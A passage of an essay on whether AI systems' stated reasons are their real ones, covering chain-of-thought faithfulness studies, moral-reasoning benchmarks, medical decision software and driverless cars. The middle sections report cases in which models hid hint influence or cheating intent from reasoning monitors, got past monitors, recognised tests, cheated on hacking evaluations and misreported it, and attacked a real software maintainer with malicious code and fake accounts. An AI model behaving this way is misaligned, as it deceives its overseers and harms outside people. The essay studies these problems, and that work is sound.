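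Role-based advice did better in person. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023), 61 students each earned nine lottery tickets for a chance at a $50 gift card. A humanoid robot then encouraged them to donate tickets to a charity event for students in difficulty. The median donation was seven tickets when the robot appealed to their role as fellow students and friends, and four when it appealed to the duty to help people in need. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test (p = .048), and the study did not test identity-based advice.

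In an unexpected result from this experiment, students who heard about duty gave fewer tickets the closer they felt to other students (r = −0.61). Among those who heard about their role, closeness made no difference. Perhaps an appeal to duty sounds wrong to someone who would have given out of friendship, just as it would sound wrong coming from Stocker's visitor.

All these experiments tested advice about what the listener should do. Phillips and Malle tested a robot's defence of its own act, which doesn't press the listener to behave differently, so the failures here don't contradict their results. But these failures do suggest that a robot defending itself should talk only about its own conduct. If it told the waiting patient that a kind person would understand, it would probably make matters worse.

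### Explained values and firm rules

Language models meet far more varied situations than a delivery robot, so their developers have more reason to rely on judgement. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses in training its Claude models. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why a model should act in certain ways. Anthropic aims at good character and judgement more than at obedience to a code, though the constitution is not a treatise in virtue ethics.

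Anthropic's main reason, which is close to McDowell's, is that rules don't cover every situation and can defeat their own purpose when followed rigidly. Its other reason is that training a model on a narrow rule could teach it a bad trait, which would then show up in unrelated conversations. Suppose developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of system that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

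Anthropic also accepts much of the case for rules. They make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, they don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and they are harder to talk a model out of. The constitution therefore keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic also wants the model to generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of its other ethical values when they conflict. It wants this because a current model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This is a sensible response to the problem of the pupil who diverges after 1000, since nobody can yet confirm from a model's past answers that it will go on as people expect.

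Suppose the hospital asks a language model to write to the patient whose painkillers came late. If the rule is "never mention another patient", anyone can check the letter in seconds, but the model can't state the one fact that would justify the delay. An instruction to be honest about the delay while respecting the other man's privacy is harder to check, since two reviewers might disagree about the sentence "someone nearby needed urgent help". But it lets the model give the patient a real reason and explain why it left out the man's name.

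Defenders of rules can answer that when reviewers disagree about a standard, a company can use it to defend almost anything afterwards. Dennis and colleagues could prove that their aircraft followed its ranking, but nobody can prove that a model has good judgement. But the smart home applied its rules correctly and still kept people in a burning building. Firm rules therefore seem best where a single violation would be catastrophic and justified exceptions are very rare. If such a rule harms someone in a case that justified an exception, the model can give them little explanation beyond the rule itself, and the developer will have to explain why the rule allowed no exceptions.

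Published explanations help because outsiders can dispute the justification before anything goes wrong. But a model trained on them can repeat them fluently even if they had no influence on its decision.

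## Are the reasons a learned system gives its real reasons?

The shopping robot's planner chose by comparing the rules each option broke, so its program could answer "why?" by reporting that comparison. A language model has nothing similar to report. It is a network of learned numbers that produces text piece by piece, and it produces both a decision and the reason for it this way.

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to decide which ward the delivery robot visits first, and the model writes that it chose Ward B because the patient there is in more pain. Pain may have determined the choice, but so may the request's place at the top of the list or a senior doctor's signature on it. The model has learned from human writing that decisions like this go with sentences about pain, so it would probably write one whatever had determined the choice, and it would have explained choosing Ward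 A just as fluently.

Many current models, including some that drive cars, write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model uses it as input. But the model also uses the original request as input, so it could choose Ward B because of the doctor's signature while its chain of thought discusses pain instead.

### Changing the facts

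One can test whether a stated reason is faithful by changing the consideration the model cites and checking whether the decision changes. The hospital could take 100 past decisions that cited pain, swap the two patients' pain scores and run the model again. If the model now picks the other ward in 90 cases, pain was the main influence on its decisions, but if it does so in only 10, pain had little effect on most of them.

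The hospital should also change things the model did not cite. If reversing the order of the list changes 30 of the 100 decisions, an explanation that mentions only pain is incomplete, even if pain also affects them.

A cited reason may have mattered even if the decision stays the same when that fact is changed. If Ward B's patient is in more pain and has also waited longer, either fact might be enough to produce the decision, as when pulling HERA's lever would have killed two people. To test this, the hospital would have to swap the facts separately and then together. Reruns also show what the model's decisions generally depend on, which is strong evidence about a particular decision but not a direct record of how it was made.

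### Influences that models do not mention

Most published studies change a part of the input that the model should not need. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and find the runs in which the model switches to C. They then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known of these studies, in which Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

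Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without the same six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs, and the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of those runs and the best in 89.9 percent. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers have some control over how often a model acknowledges a hint.

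In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but they may leave it out simply because answers usually give conclusions. Either way, a patient or relative who sees only the answer gets the less faithful account.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also notes that, for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance.

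There is also a dispute about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". The professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C, find a good argument for it and choose it for that reason. The written argument would then be a real cause of the answer, though not the only one. This is a fair point, since no account can list every cause. But the studies count only cases in which the answer changed when the hint appeared, and a listener would most want to know about a cause that changed the decision. If the doctor's signature made the model look for reasons to favour Ward B, the patient on Ward A should be told about the signature.

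Models' explanations may also include some influences and leave out others. In a study that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. Its explanations acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent. If reviewers checked only the mistakes of a model like this, its explanations could seem honest even if those for its correct answers were false.

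### A reason that made no difference

A security incident in July 2026 led to a test of a reason a model gave. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. According to AISI (2026), the model tried to slip malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who was not part of the test, into accepting the code. The attempt did no real harm.

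Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. If that belief permitted the attack, evidence against it should have made attacks rarer. The researchers therefore edited the summary of events the model was working from to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

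Two other findings make it hard to accept that the model attacked because it believed the target was simulated, even though it still concluded this after the edit changed the evidence. In many of the situations in which it attacked, it said when asked directly that an attack would harm real people. The question may have prompted a more careful assessment, but the model could have made that assessment without being asked. It also mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse, which would have given it a reason to stop. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic lists "biased reasoning" as a recurring problem in its own investigation of other incidents during cybersecurity tests.

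Asking a model afterwards what it did wrong doesn't solve the problem. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which five leading models each made 475 attempts at hacking tasks. All five sometimes cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When asked, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI does not think they were trying to deceive anyone. Some had written almost no reasoning about the step, and others had written about whether it was cheating and then done it anyway, so the moral consideration they wrote down had no effect on what they did.

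### Training that changes the account and not the conduct

Developers who try to fix this by penalising bad reasons can make the accounts less truthful. Baker and colleagues (2025), a team led from OpenAI, penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought its behaviour had greatly improved. The team therefore advises developers against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

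Training on results alone isn't safe either. According to Young, Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

A model's written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A person who multiplies two five-digit numbers on paper needs the intermediate lines, so those lines show how they got the answer, whereas someone who can do it in their head could write down anything. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, including the need to reason in writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition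 student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

This finding concerns mathematics, and it shows only what a model can do without writing, so a model may work differently when it can write. Still, choosing between two wards takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, and a current model could probably do it without its chain of thought. The chain of thought could then contain reasons other than the ones that led to the choice.

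There is some evidence that models can't yet fully control what their written reasoning says. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, tested whether models could solve problems while changing how their reasoning read, for instance by avoiding certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that 13 models managed this in between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of cases. By December, AISI found that newer models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, similarly concludes from Google's safety report on that model that Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but then does worse on hard tasks. For now, long reasoning about a hard problem is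 better evidence of why a model reached its answer than brief reasoning about an easy one.

### Scoring moral reasoning

Moral dilemmas often have more than one defensible answer, unlike the questions in the hint studies, so *MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning separately from its conclusion. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, an AI advises a person. In others it acts alone, such as a research agent deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for judging the reasoning and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model then checked which criteria the reasoning met.

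To check that the scoring didn't favour one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly.

The researchers scored the chains of thought of 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken:

| What the reasoning should do | Criteria met, on average |
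|---|---|
| Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Set out its steps clearly | 53.6% |
| Identify the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Help someone act on the dilemma | 50.1% |
| Explain how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |

Models scored lowest on the part that a justification needs most, because the patient on Ward A already knows that both patients were in pain and wants to hear why one came first. Skill at mathematics, coding or general knowledge did not predict a model's score.

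In another 150 cases, the researchers told models to reason according to a particular ethical theory. The models averaged 65.9 percent for Kant's duty-based ethics and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics, where scores ranged from 27.9 to 74.7. The lower average is consistent with virtue being hard to write down, though *MoReBench* suggests that the training data may contain more about the other two theories, or that training methods may favour them.

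For a model's explanations of its decisions, it matters more that the model can argue from any of these theories on request. If it defends sending the robot to Ward B on grounds of duty, it could also have given a utilitarian defence of the same choice. The theory it names is therefore poor evidence of what it based the decision on, unlike the shopping robot's list of rules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists this ability to answer from incompatible moral standpoints among the main obstacles to measuring a model's moral competence.

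*MoReBench* measures the quality of a model's reasoning, not whether that reasoning produced its decision. Models whose chains of thought scored well tended to give better final responses once the researchers corrected for length, but the correlation was moderate and not statistically significant (r = 0.47, p = .08). It was weaker without the correction. For some commercial models, the "chain of thought" was a summary that the company's software generated.

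### Moral reasons under the same test

A 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities separates moral competence from mere good performance and proposes something closer to a faithfulness test. According to UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of co-author Joshua May, researchers would vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details of a scenario. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the model's verdict, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. A model whose verdicts follow this pattern is at least sensitive to the right reasons.

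The scenarios must also be new, because models have already been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Their training data is unlikely to include an approved answer to one of the paper's examples, which involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

Existing results suggest that many models would have failed the part about irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be accepted. Haas and colleagues cite models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. A model whose verdict depends on a label will still offer a moral reason for it, but that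 reason can't fully explain the verdict.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to the considerations a model identifies, by checking that they stay the same when only morally irrelevant details change. *MoReBench* instead has one model grade another's moral insight, which is risky if both miss the same considerations. But a model that always cites the same irrelevant consideration would also pass the stability check, so the other half of the proposal, changing what should matter, is necessary too.

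Citing a value sincerely doesn't mean applying it well, either. *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that tests measure which values models hold but neglect whether models can work out what those values require in practice. A model could really be motivated by honesty and still misjudge what it requires in a letter to the waiting patient.

May does not think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might. Haas and colleagues accept that no test will settle which moral standards a model should meet, because these standards vary between cultures and domains.

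### People make up reasons too

It may seem unfair to ask all this of a machine when people can also fail to give their real reasons. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* describes human moral judgement as "fundamentally intuitive and affect-driven". Psychologists show this with taboo acts that harm nobody, such as the one in the title. People condemn these acts strongly but struggle to say why. Similarly, if a nurse sends the robot to Ward B because the doctor there shouted at her, but sincerely says she did it because the patient was in more pain, her account is no more faithful than the model's.

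The comparison shows that sincerity is not enough and that nobody knows their own motives perfectly. But the two accounts aren't necessarily worth the same, because a listener has more evidence than the nurse's word.

People share a practice of giving and questioning reasons. The nurse learned to give reasons among people who questioned them, and her colleagues know roughly what else might have influenced her, such as tiredness, fear or a favourite patient, so they can ask about it. Few people would think to ask whether a model's decision depended on the label "(A)". A hospital could bring a model into the practice to some extent by having staff challenge its reasons in case reviews. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* mentions a design by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) that judges a system by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. But a good justification would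 survive this scrutiny even if it had nothing to do with the decision.

Colleagues will also stop believing the nurse if they catch her giving false reasons, and she may lose her job. A model has no job to lose, and training is the nearest thing it has to punishment. In the OpenAI experiment, the penalty taught the model to keep quiet, as people also learn to do when a manager punishes them for admitting to shortcuts. Sanctions could work better on the companies and hospitals that use the model. If they were liable for its false accounts, they would have a reason to test the model's accounts.

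Once the nurse has said that the worst pain comes first, her colleagues will expect her to follow that rule next week, and she will probably expect it of herself. A reason she made up can therefore become one she really acts on. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the reasons it gave in earlier ones, and its developer may replace it within months. Engineers could log every reason the model gives, show it the relevant ones before each new decision and flag any decision that departs from them. That would make its decisions more consistent with the reasons it gives, whether or not the first one was true.

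A hospital can also check a model's stated reasons by rerunning it a thousand times with the pain scores swapped, but nobody can put a nurse back in Monday's shift to check hers. The hospital could then attach a result to each of the model's accounts, for instance that the decision changed with the pain scores in 90 percent of similar cases. With that evidence, the model's account might deserve more belief than the nurse's.

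The figure would hold only for the version the hospital tested, and only if the model behaves in tests as it does on the ward. The second condition is getting harder to meet. According to thezvi, Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being tested. The hospital would do best to test the model on real past requests that contain nothing to mark them as tests.

The patient on Ward A can't rerun anything and sees only the final answer. Whether the patient should believe that answer depends on earlier tests by the hospital, the developer or a regulator, so the patient also needs a way to find out whether anyone ran them.

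## What must a medical system account for, and to whom?

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has two options. Chemotherapy would give her an expected 24 months, many of them with nausea and exhaustion. A milder treatment at home would give her an expected 15 months with few side effects. Her hospital's software predicts these figures with a neural network trained on data from past patients. It then multiplies each figure by a quality-of-life weight chosen by the designers, on a scale from 0 for a month no better than death to 1 for a month in full health.

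| Treatment | Expected months | Weight per month | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 24 | 0.6 | 14.4 |
| Milder treatment | 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The software recommends chemotherapy. But if the woman would give a month of chemotherapy a weight of 0.5, chemotherapy would score only 12, and the milder treatment would suit her better. The recommendation changes at a weight of about 0.56, so a small difference between her values and the designers' can reverse it.

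### Who needs to know what

The patient has to consent to the treatment, so she needs to know what each option would probably be like and that the recommendation depends on a judgement about quality of life. Telling her that "the software found chemotherapy best for patients like you" hides that judgement.

She may also want to contest the recommendation. She could dispute a fact, such as a heart condition that her record lists by mistake, or the weight, if she knows that there is one. She could also object to the hospital using software for this decision at all. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, mention a proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. To use such a right, she would only have to know that software was involved.

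Her doctor has to decide whether to accept or overrule the software's advice. To do that, the doctor needs to know how often the software is right about similar patients, and whether it has missed something, such as a failing kidney. The doctor also has to explain the advice to the patient, which requires knowing where the 0.6 came from. *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship* (2023) suggests that software may be becoming a third member of that relationship.

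The hospital chose the software and is accountable for using it, so it needs to know how well the software works on its own patients and for which groups it fails. A regulator decides whether anyone may use the software, and for what, so it needs a justification beforehand.

### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think that people demand too much explanation from medical software, because medicine often works without any. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. On this view, hospitals should judge software by its accuracy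 in careful tests. If a hospital picks a less accurate program because people can follow its reasoning, some patients will have a diagnosis missed as a result.

The gains in accuracy can be real, although comparisons tend to overstate them. Bjerring and Busch cite a system that made referral errors on 5.5 percent of eye scans, against 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists in the study. The gap between the system and the clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes, as they normally can.

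An accurate system can still mislead people about what it predicts. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. Defenders of the network reply that it correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task it was tested on. That seems right, but somebody first has to notice that predicting this risk is a different task from deciding who can go home, and seeing what the model has learned helps with that.

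Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough testing instead, and caution against making explanations a requirement. Many of these methods produce a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If the map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the software recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Heat maps may also mark the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison on X-rays in which tools that used heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease.

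Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this problem mostly concerns images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor who learns that a patient's glucose level drove a prediction can judge whether that makes sense, though the doctor still has to trust that it really did. They also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate radiography machines because hospitals want people who understand how such machines fail. This is a good argument for training the people who use medical software, but a weaker one for explaining each result, since a radiographer doesn't get an explanation with every image. Their best point is that hospitals can both test a system thoroughly and ask for explanations where these are useful.

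The argument from accuracy works for only part of the cancer patient's case. It works well for the estimates of 24 and 15 months, because researchers can check them by following patients and counting. But no trial can show that 0.6 is the accurate weight for this woman. If researchers asked many patients what a month of chemotherapy was worth to them, the software could be accurate about the average patient, but she may want something quite different. The objection to heat maps doesn't address this problem either, because even a perfect explanation of how the network arrived at 24 months would not settle whether she should want them.

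Bjerring and Busch grant that AI systems will one day be more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors. Doctors would then normally be obliged to follow them, just as a general practitioner should defer to an expert on how to read a scan. But patient-centred medicine expects doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together. Bjerring and Busch argue that this is impossible with a black box, a system whose workings no practitioner can meaningfully understand. They add that a black box often differs from the ordinary gaps in medical knowledge, so the comparison with aspirin is inconclusive.

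One could answer that the woman can deliberate well with the software's predictions, because she needs to know the months and the side effects, and knowing how the network calculated them would help her little. Gerdes takes a similar middle position in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, that rigorous testing can provide much of what patients' and doctors' autonomy requires. I think this is mostly right, provided that the software reports its predictions separately instead of combining them into a single recommendation.

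The reasons behind a prediction matter when the patient has relevant information that the software lacks. Suppose the software predicts that a patient can stay at home for only 15 months, partly because she lives alone. If her daughter is about to move in, the prediction may be too low, but the patient will only think to mention the move if someone tells her that living alone affected the prediction.

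### Do explanations help doctors overrule bad advice?

An explanation should be most useful to a doctor when the software is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the researchers had deliberately given the model a systematic bias. About half the clinicians also saw explanations that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

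Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time. The AI changed this as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the result doesn't rule out some benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

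The explanations failed even though they showed the model relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps clinicians who saw the model relying on an odd part of the image assumed that it had detected something they had missed. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why, so it doesn't contradict that assumption.

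Other studies offer only slightly more support for explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, but that increase was not significant. In another, 118 people compared three kinds of explanation. They understood the AI better and trusted it more when the explanation was an image altered to show what would have changed the result. This fits the idea that people want contrasts, but none of the 118 were medical experts.

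*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes people follow advice more often will look good in such a test. Comparisons of outcomes looked good in the treasure hunt for the same reason, because the drones were competent. A better test includes bad advice or bad explanations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which intensive care doctors received both safe and unsafe recommendations for patients with sepsis. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations in ten cases without telling the doctors.

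These results are a problem for regulators. Jabbour and colleagues point out that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations to limit the harm from models' errors, although nobody had established that explanations do this. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Europe's AI Act contains transparency requirements, while the Medical Device Regulation and international standards cover the training of people who use medical devices. But if a rule requires only that developers provide an explanation, they could comply with the kind of heat map that failed in Jabbour's study. Regulators could ask developers to show that clinicians catch planted errors more often with the explanation than without it.

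Some medical systems produce results without a clinician to interpret them and catch errors, such as the software that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018 to screen people for diabetic eye disease. The regulator's check before approval has to replace a doctor's judgement in each case, so the regulator needs stronger evidence for these systems.

### Explanations that nobody has time to read

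In an emergency, even a good explanation may come at the wrong moment. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to assign simulated patients to intensive care, a ward or home during a pandemic, when there were too few beds. The professionals first worked alone, then with three versions of a software partner. One version gave advice. Another left the morally difficult decisions to the professional and made the rest. The third made every decision while the professional watched.

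The two versions that made decisions scored each patient. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild ones for 1. Each professional had already answered a questionnaire about whether to prioritize patients by age, profession, gender or having children. Each stated preference raised or lowered a patient's score by 0.25 points. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a lower score of at least 1.5 meant a ward.

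Even small adjustments like these can outweigh the severity of the illness. Suppose a professional favours people under 60, medical staff, women and parents. A childless male builder of 70 with severe symptoms scores 3 − 1 = 2 and goes to a ward. A nurse of 40 with children and only average symptoms scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to intensive care. An accurate explanation to the builder's family would have to mention his age, job, gender and childlessness, and the professional might well be shocked to hear it.

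The seven professionals hardly read the explanations while working, mainly because of time pressure. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," said one who was watching the software make decisions. Afterwards, all seven called the explanations useful.

Many professionals changed their minds when the software's advice differed from their own opinion. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the answers of ten non-experts. One sentence about where the advice came from might have helped more than a list of the factors behind it. The professionals also felt responsible only for decisions they made themselves, and stating their values in advance did not make them feel in control of the software.

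A test with seven people who all saw the versions in the same order can't establish much, but the problem with timing is plausible for any busy ward. The hospital has to examine the scoring rule before an emergency, when people have time to argue about it. During the emergency, the doctor probably needs little more than a warning when a case falls outside what the software can handle. Patients and their families should be able to get an account afterwards.

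### When a machine decides to end life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments, with 5,837 participants in total, on a decision in which the patient often can't take part. In the basic story, Andy has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will probably never wake up, then turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision on a seven-point scale.

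People approved more of turning off life support when the doctor was human, by 0.76 points among English speakers and 0.52 among Czech speakers. Approval was still lower when an AI only gave a recommendation and a human doctor made the decision.

The gap disappeared in two conditions. People approved equally of human and robot doctors who kept Andy's life support on. Their approval also didn't differ significantly when the doctor removed the respirator of a conscious, terminally ill patient who had asked to die. The paper's abstract includes lethal drugs in the second condition, but the detailed results show a significant gap for lethal drugs.

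The patient's consent alone does not seem to make people accept a machine's decision. The same experiment included three other ways of letting the patient die or causing the death, all at the patient's request, and people preferred the human doctor in all three. Removing the respirator was the exception, but this is uncertain. The gap was 0.29 points, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to 0.70.

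The result for keeping life support on also changed between experiments. When another experiment described both doctors as highly competent, people approved equally of either doctor turning life support off, but now rated the human's decision to keep it on 0.47 points higher. Laakasuo and colleagues admit that no existing theory predicts where the gap will appear.

In the last experiment, 1,097 people read about an AI doctor that turned off life support and either explained how its algorithm worked or said why this was hard to explain. The explanation raised approval by only 0.21 points and accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. Raising the AI's accuracy by about 12 percentage points would have had the same effect.

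This is weaker support for the argument from accuracy than it looks, because the AI doctor explained only its method, for instance that it used a linear regression. It did not say why ending Andy's life support was right, or what he would have wanted. The experiment therefore tested a causal explanation, and Phillips and Malle's results suggest that a justification might have had more effect. Laakasuo and colleagues propose that future studies mention the patient's earlier instructions or the family's consent. If the AI doctor cited Andy's written wish in half the stories, the experiment would show whether people object to a machine making this decision at all, or only to a machine making it without a reason that Andy could have accepted.

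### Consent at the bedside, outcomes in triage

The cancer patient's choice mainly affects her own life, so a norm of consent suits it best. The software can predict outcomes, but it should not replace her judgment of how much each outcome matters with its designers' judgment. It could report that chemotherapy would probably give her nine more months, describe what most of those months would be like, and leave the decision to her. If she wants a recommendation, the doctor can ask how much she would value a month spent on chemotherapy and enter that figure. A system built on this norm can also justify waiting for her answer, because she and her doctor already share the norm.

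Consent can't settle who gets the last bed in intensive care, because both patients may want it. If the hospital weighs outcomes, it can give either family a reason for its decision. Suppose intensive care would raise the builder's chance of survival from 20 to 40 percent and the nurse's from 85 to 95 percent. He should get the bed because he gains 20 percentage points and she gains 10, although she got it under the scoring rule. Her family may still disagree, but they can check the figures and see that nobody counted his childlessness against him. Norms should also limit the weighing, for instance by ruling out gender altogether.

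A family that loses a bed this way has a strong claim to understand the procedure. HealthExec quotes Babic and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of explainable AI, as accepting that in some contexts fairness requires a hospital to use a model people can understand from the outset, even if it is less accurate. In triage, lower accuracy means more deaths, so the hospital should estimate how many before choosing such a model. Consent still matters here, because the builder may refuse the bed.

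## What must a driverless car account for, and when?

The woman with cancer could take days to consider her hospital's recommendation, but a driverless car may have less than a second to act. On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out between two vehicles. She had minor injuries. Waymo, which operates the taxi, told reporters that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). Braking by that much on a dry road takes roughly two-thirds of a second.

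The explanations people can reasonably ask for depend on when they ask. Before its cars carry anyone, a company can justify how they drive, including how fast they pass schools. During an ordinary ride, a passenger may want to know why the car has stopped. In the moments before a crash, there is no time to give a reason, and the person in danger could do nothing with one. After a crash, the injured person and the investigators can ask what the car detected and why it was going at that speed.

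### Two paths past a cyclist

Much of the justification needed in advance concerns how a car distributes risk among road users. A car that gives a cyclist more room usually moves closer to something else. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that makes such trade-offs explicit. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each poses to each road user. It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. From the rest, it chooses the path with the best combined score for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination.

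The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do them, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is expected utility with harm in place of utility. The harm estimate depends on the masses and speeds involved, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Age, gender and property damage are deliberately excluded.

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist in roadworks, with a concrete barrier on its other side, when the cyclist wobbles. Path A keeps the car close to the cyclist, and path B takes it towards the barrier. With invented and unrealistically high numbers, the risks might look like this:

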